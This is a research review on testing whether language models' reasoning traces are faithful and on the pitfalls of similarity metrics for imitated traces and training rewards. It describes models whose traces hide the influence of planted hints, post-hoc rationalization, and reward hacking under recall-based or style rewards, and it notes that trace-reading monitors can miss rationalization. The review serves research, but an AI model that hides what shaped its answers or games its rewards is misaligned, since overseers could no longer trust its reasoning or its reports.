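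Across four small models and four datasets, between 22 and 71 per cent of traces counted as faithful on the test. Both extremes come from StrategyQA, a general-knowledge dataset, where the figure was 22 per cent for Phi-3 and 71 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. Adding mistakes to traces on the same dataset changed the answer for 50 per cent of Phi-3's traces and 48 per cent of Llama's. The two models therefore differ widely on the first test but hardly at all on the second.

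Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since unlearning can fail and a model may have several routes to the same answer. But some of the changed answers could be side effects of unlearning. With Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, unlearning a sentence changed 4.3 per cent of the answers to other questions. If a trace has five sentences and each has an independent 4.3 per cent chance of changing the answer by accident, 20 per cent of traces would pass without being faithful. The reported pass rate was 31 per cent. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same calculation gives about 15 per cent, far below the reported 71 per cent, so side effects can't account for most of that result.

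The study also makes a rare direct comparison between human judgment and an intervention. In a sample of 100, people rated from 1 to 5 how well individual steps supported the model's answer. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the drop in the answer's probability after unlearning, or 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose unlearning had made the answer more likely. If human ratings track the effects of interventions this weakly, a metric could match the ratings perfectly and still predict those effects poorly.

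### Is an unmentioned hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test in particular. They argue that a trace leaves things out because it has to compress a vast computation into a few sentences, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They tested three small models with three kinds of hint: a line saying that a Stanford professor favours an answer, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares marking the correct options in the prompt's examples. By the usual standard, at least 80 per cent of the traces were unfaithful in every setting. They then asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question they generated 128 samples, kept the n samples that gave the hinted answer, and counted the c samples among these that mentioned the hint. Their measure,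 *faithful@k*, is the probability that at least one of k samples mentions it:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \text{mean over questions of} \left( 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \right)$$

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B got close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, extra samples made little difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

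The formula makes this evidence weaker than it looks. If 10 of 100 samples mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.84, even though nine in ten traces omit it. The measure can't fall as k grows, and it rises if at least one sample mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, all three hints should show similar growth. But a hint that only 0.2 per cent of samples mention would reach just 0.03 at k = 16, which would look flat on a graph. Random mentions at different rates could therefore produce much the same pattern. Users also usually see only one trace, so it doesn't help them if the model would have mentioned the hint in another.

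Their other experiment is more persuasive. They took traces that the model wrote after seeing a hint but that never mention the hint, and placed them after the original question with the hint removed. The traces still made the hinted answer more likely, so part of the hint's influence had passed through the written argument.

Whether this makes such a trace faithful depends on what counts as having led the model to its answer. The argument in the trace did, at least in part, but the professor's opinion led the model to that argument, and the trace doesn't say so. Even if the trace counts as faithful, it would mislead someone who wants to know whether an authority swayed the model. Zaman and Srivastava conclude only that a missing mention doesn't by itself prove that a trace is unfaithful. That seems right, and it means that researchers should report the hint test as a measure of disclosure.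 *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests a way to learn more, by resampling the trace from different points to see where the hint begins to shift the answer.

The numbers are uncertain because the LLM judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint was inaccurate. Its precision was 36 per cent, and its recall was 31 per cent, which means it missed most real mentions. The researchers repeated their comparisons with other tests on traces that contained no hint words, and the findings held.

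### How far the tests agree

In those comparisons, whether a trace counted as faithful depended heavily on the test. Zaman and Srivastava took the traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer then changed, that counts as a sign that the trace was faithful. More than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one. By the unlearning test, at least half of the failed traces from Llama 3.2 3B that they could evaluate were faithful.

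Some tests even tend to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues examined a score computed by removing one step at a time and measuring how much the probability of the answer changes, where a larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful trace. Against the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench, its AUROC was 0.349, below the 0.5 expected by chance. They suggest that a model that can really solve a problem recovers easily when a step is missing, while an argument built around a given answer fails without it.

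Since the human labels are based on visible signs, flaws in the labels could explain that result on its own. But the score also did badly on traces labelled by the hint test, with 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers admit that this second result is less independent than it seems, because all the "genuine" traces came from problems the model could already solve, where removing a step should matter least.

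The edited models provide a cleaner check because the researchers chose which explanation was faithful to which model. Zaman and Srivastava ran seven faithfulness tests on them, including early answering and adding mistakes, and report that all seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Testing faithfulness therefore requires access to the model, but access is far from enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that training a model to do better on one test doesn't reliably improve its results on others, and recommends using the tests together.

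Some of the disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things. Cutting the trace tests whether the model used the text, adding hints tests whether it disclosed a known influence, and unlearning tests whether it relied on the stated facts. A trace could pass one and fail another without either test being wrong. A fully faithful trace should pass all three, though it might fail if the model can redo its working. Passing all three wouldn't rule out an influence that nobody thought to test.

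### Do text scores predict the results?

No published study seems to compare BERTScore, ROUGE or whole-text cosine similarity with the results of intervention tests on the same traces, which is surprising given how many researchers use these scores. Two studies come fairly close.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured similarity inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features that researchers can treat as concepts. They computed the cosine between the features active when the model answered directly and those active when it answered after a reasoning trace. Then they removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The cosines were fairly high, but their correlation with this causal effect was weak at best. Of the cases with an above-median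 effect, 53 per cent also had an above-median cosine, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Activations are closer to the model's computation than any text is, but their similarity was still a poor indicator of how much the shared features affected the answer.

Angdembay and colleagues did use text, training a simple classifier on trace embeddings from RoBERTa, the same family of encoder that BERTScore uses for English. It distinguished hint-flipped from genuine traces with an AUROC of 0.611 for Llama and 0.751 for Qwen. The identical-text argument leaves room for statistical evidence of this kind, but the classifier may have learned to recognise hard problems, because the flipped traces came from problems the model had first got wrong and the genuine ones from problems it had got right. On human-labelled traces with wrong answers, its AUROC was 0.476, no better than chance.

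In another of their experiments, the problems were the same, but the model either solved a problem normally or received the correct answer with an instruction to justify it. The text classifier scored only 0.502 for Llama and 0.564 for Qwen, while a classifier trained on the model's own activations scored 0.739 and 0.809. The researchers got those activations by feeding the question and the trace back through the model without the instruction to justify the answer. The difference must therefore have been in the text, but the general-purpose embeddings did not capture it.

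A reference-based similarity score might do better or worse than this classifier. Testing this wouldn't be hard, because Angdembay and colleagues plan to release 898 hint-flipped and 2,379 genuine traces. A fair test would need flipped and genuine traces for the same questions, references that don't favour either group, and a baseline given only the question. Without these, a similarity score could appear to detect unfaithful traces when it was only detecting difficult problems.

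## How close imitated traces come to the originals

Some companies show users a model's answer, perhaps with a short summary of its reasoning, but not the reasoning trace itself. Researchers have trained models to write replacement traces, mostly for *distillation*, where a smaller student model learns from a larger model's traces. When the larger model's traces are public, researchers can compare the replacements with the originals. They can also train students on each kind of trace to see whether closer imitations are more useful.

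### Imitating DeepSeek-R1

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang and colleagues had a model write traces from a question and DeepSeek-R1's answer, and in some versions also from a summary of R1's trace. They compared these traces with R1's originals using overlap metrics, not embeddings. Their token F1 combines precision and recall as BERTScore does, but it counts only exact token matches. They also trained two student models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the traces and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

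| Imitating model's training | Summary given? | Average tokens | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Llama student (%) | Qwen student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | Yes | 979 | 35.4 | 17.6 | – | – |
| A weaker model's traces | No | 5,434 | 49.0 | 21.7 | 44.8 | 66.4 |
| A weaker model's traces | Yes | 4,972 | 52.8 | 24.8 | 50.2 | 71.8 |
| R1's traces | No | 6,021 | 57.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 74.1 |
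| R1's traces | Yes | 5,767 | 64.4 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 74.4 |
| (R1's originals) | – | 6,131 | 100 | 100 | 59.6 | 72.2 |

The 64.4 comes from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives 58.0 for the same condition. The lower figure seems more likely to be correct. For the models trained on R1's traces, adding a summary raised ROUGE-L by 1.2 points and ROUGE-1, which counts single words, by 1.4, so the 7-point gain in token F1 implied by 64.4 would be unusually large.

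Prompting alone scored badly partly because its traces were short. If each token can match only once, the F1 of a 979-token text against a 6,131-token one can't exceed 2 × 979/(979 + 6,131) = 0.28, even if every token in the short text also occurs in the long one. The ROUGE-1 score was 26.8 out of 100, almost at that limit. Token F1 exceeded the limit, presumably because it treats repeated tokens differently. Some of the improvement from training therefore comes from producing longer traces.

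Even the best imitations match R1's words much more closely than its word order. Traces from a model trained on R1's traces and given a summary in the prompt scored 66.8 on ROUGE-1 but only 29.2 on ROUGE-L. It would help to know how much two of R1's own traces for the same question overlap, since we can't expect an imitation to overlap more than that.

### Close traces and useful traces

The imitations closest to R1 were not always the best for teaching. Llama's accuracy was lowest after training on the two sets with the lowest F1, but it was higher after training on the set at 57.1 than on the set at 64.4 or the originals. The last two differences are small. The gap between 62.0 and 59.2 per cent is 14 problems out of 500, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of problems alone. If the true F1 of the set at 64.4 is 58.0, that set and the one at 57.1 were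 about equally close to R1.

So we can't safely conclude that training on the less similar traces helped Llama more, but traces with an F1 of only 57 did help it about as much as the originals. On JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions, however, the Qwen student scored 43.7 per cent after training on the originals and at most 37.1 per cent after training on imitations.

Zhang and colleagues think imitations can teach a student model better than R1's traces can, because R1's traces contain backtracking and dead ends, which are noise for the student. They think a model that knows the answer can write clean forward reasoning instead. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the imitations that did best were 94 to 98 per cent as long as R1's traces. A published imitation of another model, GPT-5.4 mini, still stops to check whether there are "other possibilities", although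 the imitating model had been given the answer.

If their explanation is right, it is also a reason to doubt that an imitated trace records the original search. Suppose R1 tries to factorise an expression, gives up and multiplies out the brackets instead. A trace that starts by multiplying out the brackets is valid and probably easier to learn from, but it leaves out the failed attempt, so a reader would think the problem was easier for R1 than it was.

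### When knowing the answer makes traces worse

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that showing a model the answer can make its traces much worse as training data. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 maths problems, once from the problem alone and once with the correct answer and a request to reach it. They kept only traces with correct final answers and trained a copy of the model on each set. On MATH500, the copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1 per cent, and the other scored 78.9 per cent.

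When the model had seen the answer, it tended to mention it early. The answer appeared in the first fifth of 47.4 per cent of these traces, compared with 26.6 per cent of the others. To find out whether this caused the harm, Lee and colleagues took the 438 traces with an early answer and deleted the line that first stated it. A student trained on the cut traces scored 88.8 per cent, compared with 64.2 per cent for one trained on the uncut traces. Two more training runs on the uncut traces gave 66.0 and 71.8 per cent, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though it is large in all three comparisons.

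The deleted line was typically about 1.4 per cent of the trace, so the cut trace has a ROUGE-L recall of roughly 0.986 against the uncut one. An edit that would barely change a similarity score therefore made a difference of about 20 points to what a student learned.

Most of the harm came from the instruction to reach the answer, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the R1 results. With a more neutral instruction, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 1.3 or less, even though the answer was still visible. Zhang and colleagues trained their imitating model to reproduce real traces rather than to justify an answer, which may be why its traces did less harm. Their Llama student also had more room to improve, since it started at 42.1 per cent on MATH500, compared with 95.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

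### Monologues written with the answer in hand

Another method is to ask a model openly for an imitation. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a model a question and a final response, and ask for a first-person monologue that sounds like someone seeing the problem for the first time. They tell the model to use the response privately and never hint at having seen it.

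If the model follows these instructions well, it writes a plausible monologue that leaves out what it relied on most, so the monologue is an unfaithful account of how the model wrote it. The monologue could still happen to resemble the reasoning of the model that produced the response. Shen and colleagues measured this resemblance after training a small model to prefer real traces to imitations.

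One test used an LLM judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, instead of a similarity metric. For each problem, the judge saw a real trace and two imitations, one based on the response that went with the real trace and the other on a different model's response with the same final answer. The judge picked the matching imitation as more similar 57 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model, with ties counted as half. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, did so 55 to 58 per cent of the time. Final responses therefore contain some clues to a model's habits. But the test only shows which imitation is closer to the real trace, and both could be far from it.

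Students trained on these imitations did better than students trained on real traces in 10 of 12 comparisons on school maths, competition maths and graduate-level science. With responses from DeepSeek, for example, they scored 33.2 per cent on MATH500, compared with 23.0 per cent for students trained on real traces. The science scores cast some doubt on what the students had learned, because none reached 20 per cent on four-option questions, where guessing would get about 25. They must often have failed to give a usable answer, and the imitations may have helped partly by teaching them to finish their answers.

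Shen and colleagues caution that better student accuracy doesn't establish that a method has recovered the original reasoning. They also warn against treating the imitations as verbatim records of a model's internal reasoning.

Asking a model to hide the answer may even make its writing depend more on it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this dependence in three ways. One is an overlap score, the weighted share of the answer's distinctive words that also occur in the trace. Another, *probabilistic anchoring*, measures how much the trace helps a model predict the answer. The third, *trajectory anchoring*, measures how much easier the answer makes it for the model to predict each token:

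$$A = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ H(\text{token}_t \mid Q, \text{trace so far}) - H(\text{token}_t \mid Q, \text{answer}, \text{trace so far}) \right]$$

Here T is the number of tokens, Q is the question and H is the entropy of the model's predictions. If the model is equally uncertain with and without the answer, A is 0.

When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the overlap score fell from 41.9 to 40.2 and probabilistic anchoring fell from 52.3 to 50.6, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5 (all on a rescaled range). They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. The changes are modest, but someone who checked only the overlap score would have thought the instruction was helping.

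The instruction barely helped student models either. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 per cent on AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, before this training. It scored 33.3 per cent after training on ordinary traces written with the answer visible, and 35.0 per cent after training on traces that hid the answer. Some of the loss probably came from the training questions, which included little competition maths.

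### Rewriting a trace so that it teaches less

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes PART, a method for rewriting real traces so that people can still follow them but other models learn less from them. PART first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", then moves each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it.

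PART's rewritten traces had a mean cosine similarity of 0.950 to the originals, compared with 0.889 for summaries. An approximate-matching search for fragments of the originals found 91 per cent of them in the rewritten traces but only 18 per cent in the summaries. So a summary can lose most of the original's text and still have a cosine similarity of almost 0.9.

Student accuracy fell in every test. The average drop over four benchmarks in maths, coding and science was between 6.1 and 12.5 points, depending on the student and the training data. On AIME 2024, a student with 14 billion parameters fell from 43.8 to 25.8 per cent, and one with 32 billion fell from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 13.5 per cent is the larger student's 7.3-point drop as a share of its starting score.

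Ding and colleagues also asked 31 people to compare pairs of traces for how informative they were. Most people found PART's versions about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. This is reasonable evidence that the rewriting keeps the content, although there were only 62 comparisons of each kind. The questionnaire didn't cover whether readers could still tell how the model had worked.

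The rewriting misrepresents how the model reasoned. In the paper's example, the original trace shows uncertainty about what the question is asking, while the rewritten one opens by stating the goal. The rewriting also moves conclusions earlier, which makes the model appear to have reached each one before it had any reasons. A reader could easily mistake a genuine derivation for post-hoc reasoning, and could not detect the mistake from a cosine similarity of 0.950.

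PART is a mild version of this kind of defence. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that it preserves meaning better than other defences but has a limited effect on student models. In their own method, a language model rewrites the traces under an instruction chosen for how much it lowers student models' performance. The rewritten text must stay coherent and the answer must stay correct. This method reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent.

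The rewriting also raised the accuracy of the original model's answers on a set of competition problems by about 22 per cent, because the rewriting model corrected mistakes along the way. These corrections make the traces more valid but less faithful. If a model forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59, and its trace faithfully records 85, a corrected trace would end in 95, an answer the model never reached.

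### Telling imitations from originals

PART's traces are easy to recognise despite their high cosine similarity to the originals. Words associated with self-talk made up 2.9 per cent of the original traces but 0.4 per cent of the rewritten ones. A threshold on the frequency of these words separated the two with an F1 of 0.93, and caught 88.3 per cent of rewritten traces with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. But this test detects a particular style, so an imitation full of "Hmm" and "Wait" would pass as an original.

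A more general sign is how early the answer appears. In the traces Lee and colleagues collected, the answer came within the first 5 per cent of the text in 41.9 per cent of those written with the answer visible and 13.3 per cent of the others. Classifying single traces by this sign would give a balanced accuracy of only 0.64. The sign works better on whole collections. Across eight models, the more a model's rate of early answers rose when it could see the answer, the more accuracy its student tended to lose (correlation 0.96).

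General-purpose embeddings seem to be worse at this. Angdembay and colleagues trained an embedding classifier that did little better than chance at telling normal solutions from justifications of a given answer. They used different traces and models, so the comparison is only rough.

Embeddings are better at recognising a shared method. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compared cosine similarity with an LLM judge's verdict on whether two traces for the same competition problem took the same approach. The judge agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9 per cent of pairs, but the pairs came only from the most and least similar thirds, which makes agreement easier. The judge also found different approaches in almost a quarter of the high-similarity pairs, which weakens the paper's conclusion that embeddings rarely rate different solutions as similar.

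Text can also reveal which model wrote a trace. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had a language model list habits that distinguish two models' traces, such as circular reasoning, and trained a classifier on those habits. It identified the right model 80 to 100 per cent of the time when the two differed substantially in size, family or speciality, but did worse when they were more alike. Even overlap scores can, to some extent, identify which model a student model learned from. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), comparing shared n-grams identified the right model 33.3 or 49.5 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the samples, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

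These methods identify a style or an author, and a good imitator could copy both. LLM judges can look for dependence on the answer directly, but their ratings are hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues asked two judges to rate how much a known answer seemed to drive each trace. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the traces that hid the answer slightly more dependent than ordinary ones (3.59 against 3.56), while GPT-5.4 rated them slightly less dependent (4.38 against 4.48). Both gave their lowest ratings, 2.70 and 3.04, to traces from the researchers' own method, which outlines the steps first. The model that wrote those traces had also seen the answer, so a low rating doesn't mean a trace came from solving the problem.

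For some imitations, no reader of the text could do better than chance at telling them from the originals. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to reproduce original traces word for word from prompts that already contain the answer. Only the way the model produces the text differs, so detecting the difference requires access to the model. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's activations to distinguish answers that depended on a hint from answers the model would have given anyway. The classifiers did better than a monitor that read the trace, by a lot on Qwen and Gemma models and somewhat on Llama.

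## What happens when models are trained to raise the score

In most of the tests described so far, the metric did not influence the texts it scored. When a developer uses the metric to choose traces or train a model, the resulting texts include more traces that the metric overrates, so its past agreement with human judgments may no longer hold.

### How selection finds a metric's errors

Suppose a metric's score is the sum of a text's true quality and an error, which vary independently, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71, which would be a very good result on single texts. If a developer generates 100 texts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 points above average, but the text's quality will be only about 1.8 points above average, because about half of the gain in score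 is error.

The metric also becomes less useful for further selection. Among the top 1 per cent of texts by score, its correlation with quality is only 0.30, because the scores are nearly equal while quality still varies a lot.

Normally distributed errors are a mild case. Suppose instead that one text in 1,000 is nonsense that gets the metric's highest score. A test on 1,000 texts would include about one of these, which would barely change the measured agreement. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 4 texts would get nonsense 0.4 per cent of the time, but one who keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 would get it 63 per cent of the time.

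### Reranking, consensus and training

*Reranking* means generating several candidates, scoring them and keeping the one with the highest score. It leaves the model unchanged, so it can exploit an error in the metric only if one of the candidates already has a feature that the metric wrongly rewards. Developers usually rerank with a reference-free metric, because someone who already had a good reference solution would have little need for the model's.

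*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* gets round the missing reference by comparing the candidates with each other. It chooses the candidate with the highest average similarity to the rest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C| - 1} \sum_{y' \in C,\; y' \neq y} \mathrm{sim}(y, y')$$

where C is the set of candidates. This favours a consensus, which is often sensible, but the metric decides what counts as one. Suppose the correct answer is 9 and the candidates are "x equals 7", "x equals 8", "x is nine" and "the value is 9". If the metric gives 0.96 to the two candidates that differ only in a digit and 0.90 to every other pair, each wrong candidate averages 0.92 and each right one 0.90. MBR decoding therefore picks a wrong answer, although half the candidates are right and the two wrong ones disagree with each other. Counting votes for each answer would have picked 9.

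Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It needs references only for the training problems, so any similarity metric can serve as the reward. Texts that score well become more likely in the next round, and a text that was too rare to turn up in a test can become the model's usual output. Developers often limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model writes text y with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the reward is $r(y)$ and the strength of the penalty is $\kappa$, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is a model that writes y with probability

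$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\kappa}}$$

Suppose nonsense has an original probability of 0.1 per cent and scores one point more than any other text. At the optimum, its probability rises to 0.7 per cent if κ is 0.5 and to 96 per cent if κ is 0.1. Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, but a weak penalty can't be relied on to prevent rare errors from becoming common.

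GRPO, a common training algorithm, can also magnify tiny differences in the score, because it divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same prompt. Four attempts with BERTScores of 0.951, 0.952, 0.953 and 0.954 affect training as strongly as four with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. When good attempts all score about the same, the model may learn mostly from differences that no reader would notice.

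### Translation systems trained on metrics

Translation researchers have deliberately optimised for their metrics to find the metrics' faults. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich used the metric COMET to choose translations through minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that extra training on artificial examples didn't fully fix this.

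In 2023, Yan and colleagues trained translation models directly on several metrics. With BLEURT as the reward, training produced "universal" translations, sentences that get high BLEURT scores almost regardless of the source text. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to include such a sentence, because no translator or normal translation system would produce it.

The 2025 WMT exercise gives some evidence from systems that developers built to translate well, not to expose a metric's flaws. COMET-22's agreement rose when Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have trained on metrics, which is part of a wider pattern. The systems they kept were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

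| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, without a reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Candidate-only baseline | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET-22 and MetricX agreed better with people after the tuned systems were removed, as expected if those systems had learned to produce translations that the metrics overrate. The size of the effect is uncertain because removing systems also changes the pool in other ways. For Command R7B, a small LLM judge that few developers would train on, agreement with people fell by 0.090, which is more than COMET-22 gained.

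BERTScore's agreement hardly changed, but this doesn't show that BERTScore is hard to exploit. Lavie and colleagues point out that developers today are unlikely to tune their systems on overlap or embedding metrics. The full pool probably contained few, if any, systems trained to raise BERTScore, so removing the tuned systems could not show the effect of such training. A fair test would need a pool that includes systems trained on BERTScore.

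The organisers also used automatic metrics to choose which translation systems people would evaluate. They included some systems whose output was in the wrong language, dialect or script, because the metrics had shown no major problem.

### Rewards for resembling a human critique

A similarity reward designed to be hard to exploit can improve a model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique two responses and say which is better. A model can easily guess the right verdict because there are only two options. Even strong models often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (26 per cent of the time) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34 per cent). The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critic.

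They used a language model instead of embeddings to extract the main points from both critiques and match them. To choose a formula, they compared several against labels for 49 critiques. With GPT-5 mini as the matcher, recall and F1 each agreed with 42 of the 49 labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall over all points, including minor ones, agreed with 46, the most of any option. They still chose F1 because they found that recall tends to cause reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

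This is probably because an extra criticism can never lower recall but can lower F1. Suppose a human critic makes three main points. A model that makes only two of them has a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. A model that lists twelve criticisms, including all three, has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.40. A model rewarded for recall therefore has an incentive to list as many criticisms as it can. The 49 labelled critiques couldn't show this because the models that wrote them hadn't yet been trained on the reward. Two formulas that agreed equally well with the labels on those critiques can therefore lead to very different behaviour once models are trained on them.

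Wang and colleagues limited the reward in two other ways. A critique earned the similarity bonus only if its verdict was also right, and an F1 above 0.5 earned the full bonus, so copying the human critic more closely than that added no reward. Both models they trained this way chose the better response more often than models trained on the verdict alone, and the lead was stable after about 70 training steps.

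### Rewards for resembling medical reasoning

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* compares a word-overlap reward with a path reward based on a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which drug treats which disease. Each multiple-choice question comes from a path through the graph, a chain of facts that leads to the answer. The overlap reward is the number of distinct words that the model's trace shares with a reference trace by Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided by the number of distinct words in the two traces combined. The path reward is the share of words from the path's medical terms that occur in the model's trace, plus a small bonus for matching at least two.

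The paper's results are less clear than its conclusion that the path reward is better and that the overlap reward encourages mimicry of style. The researchers first used reinforcement learning alone to train an 8-billion-parameter model that started at 65.0 per cent accuracy. Every run included a reward for the correct answer.

| Reward | 5,000 questions | 10,000 questions | 24,660 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
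| Correct answer only | 69.4% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| With word overlap | 68.0% | 65.7% | 65.8% |
| With graph path | 67.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |

The overlap reward did slightly better than the path reward on the two smaller training sets and worse on the largest. Neither did as well as rewarding correct answers alone.

The model was most accurate when it first learned from worked examples, which brought it to 70.9 per cent, and then trained on 5,000 questions by reinforcement learning. Combining the path reward with a heavy penalty for wrong answers gave 82.2 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for the penalty alone. This is reasonable evidence that the path reward helped, but there was no matching run with the overlap reward. Oddly, accuracy was 79.3 per cent with the path reward alone but 68.0 per cent when the researchers added an ordinary reward for correct answers, so a difference of two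 or three points may not mean much.

The path reward also measures word overlap, and it has the weakness of recall. A trace gets full coverage if it mentions all the right terms, even if it connects them incorrectly. Since the questions come from the same paths, a model could probably cover many of these terms by restating the question and the answer options. The path reward differs from the overlap reward mainly in its reference, which contains the facts needed for the answer and none of Gemini's phrasing.

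A third reward in the paper scored "thinking quality". It gave half its points for writing more than 20 characters, and the rest for numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". A model can do all of this without solving the problem, and the researchers found that the reward was often unstable and led to reward hacking. Combining all the rewards after training on the worked examples gave 55.2 per cent accuracy, well below the level before any training. The paper doesn't establish which reward caused the drop.

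### Training on BERTScore alone

The clearest test of BERTScore as a reward comes from a different task. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) recorded a language model's internal activations at the last token of a short text, then trained a second model to reconstruct the text from them. BERTScore seems well suited to this task because the original text is an ideal reference.

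The second model first learned to reproduce the original texts word for word. It then wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and the researchers trained it to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. One reward was BERTScore. Two others used questions, either about the gist of the text or about a detail. A separate model answered the question from the reconstruction alone, and a judge checked the answer against the original. These are the results on 1,560 new texts:

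| Reward used in training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this stage) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore improved neither the answers nor BERTScore itself. Since the score didn't rise, the model was not exploiting the metric. The first stage may have already taught the model most of what BERTScore rewards, because reproducing a text word for word also gives a high BERTScore.

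The question-based rewards made the reconstructions more useful for answering questions while BERTScore fell, so a developer who monitored only BERTScore would have rejected the better models. An example in the paper's introduction helps explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. A text says that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony on a certain date, and a fluent reconstruction gives the wrong host or date. Most of the words still match, but a question about that detail would expose the mistake.

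The gains from the question-based rewards may be somewhat inflated, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied both the rewards and the final scores. Training on gist questions also lowered the F1 for names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201. When Zhao and colleagues added a reward for matching names and numbers to a mixture of gist and detail questions, that F1 rose from 0.211 to 0.228, and scores on the questions fell only slightly.

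### Mixed rewards that include BERTScore

BERTScore has a better record as one part of a mixed reward for answers that have no single correct wording. In Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a model answers questions about medical images. It trains first on questions with fixed options, where only the correct option earns the reward, and then on open questions with the reward

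$$R = 0.7 \times \frac{\text{BLEU-1} + \text{ROUGE-1}}{2} + 0.3 \times \text{BERTScore}$$

BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 count single words. A smaller reward for the right format is added to R.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on the open questions, but the three metrics used to score it were also its reward, so the higher scores don't show that its answers got better. Accuracy on questions with fixed options is a more independent check. It rose from 68.1 to 79.5 per cent on the datasets used in training and from 48.5 to 54.2 per cent on others, though training on fixed options must account for some of this. Training on both kinds of question at once, rather than one after the other, gave 77.5 and 53.0 per cent, so the order made a modest difference.

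Short answers probably help. The reference answers average about five tokens, which leaves little room for padding, and matching most of the words often, though not always, means being right. If the reference is "left lung" and the model answers "right lung", BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 are both 0.5. With a BERTScore of 0.95, the wrong answer would still get a reward of 0.64. A long reasoning trace offers many more ways to match the reference without being right.

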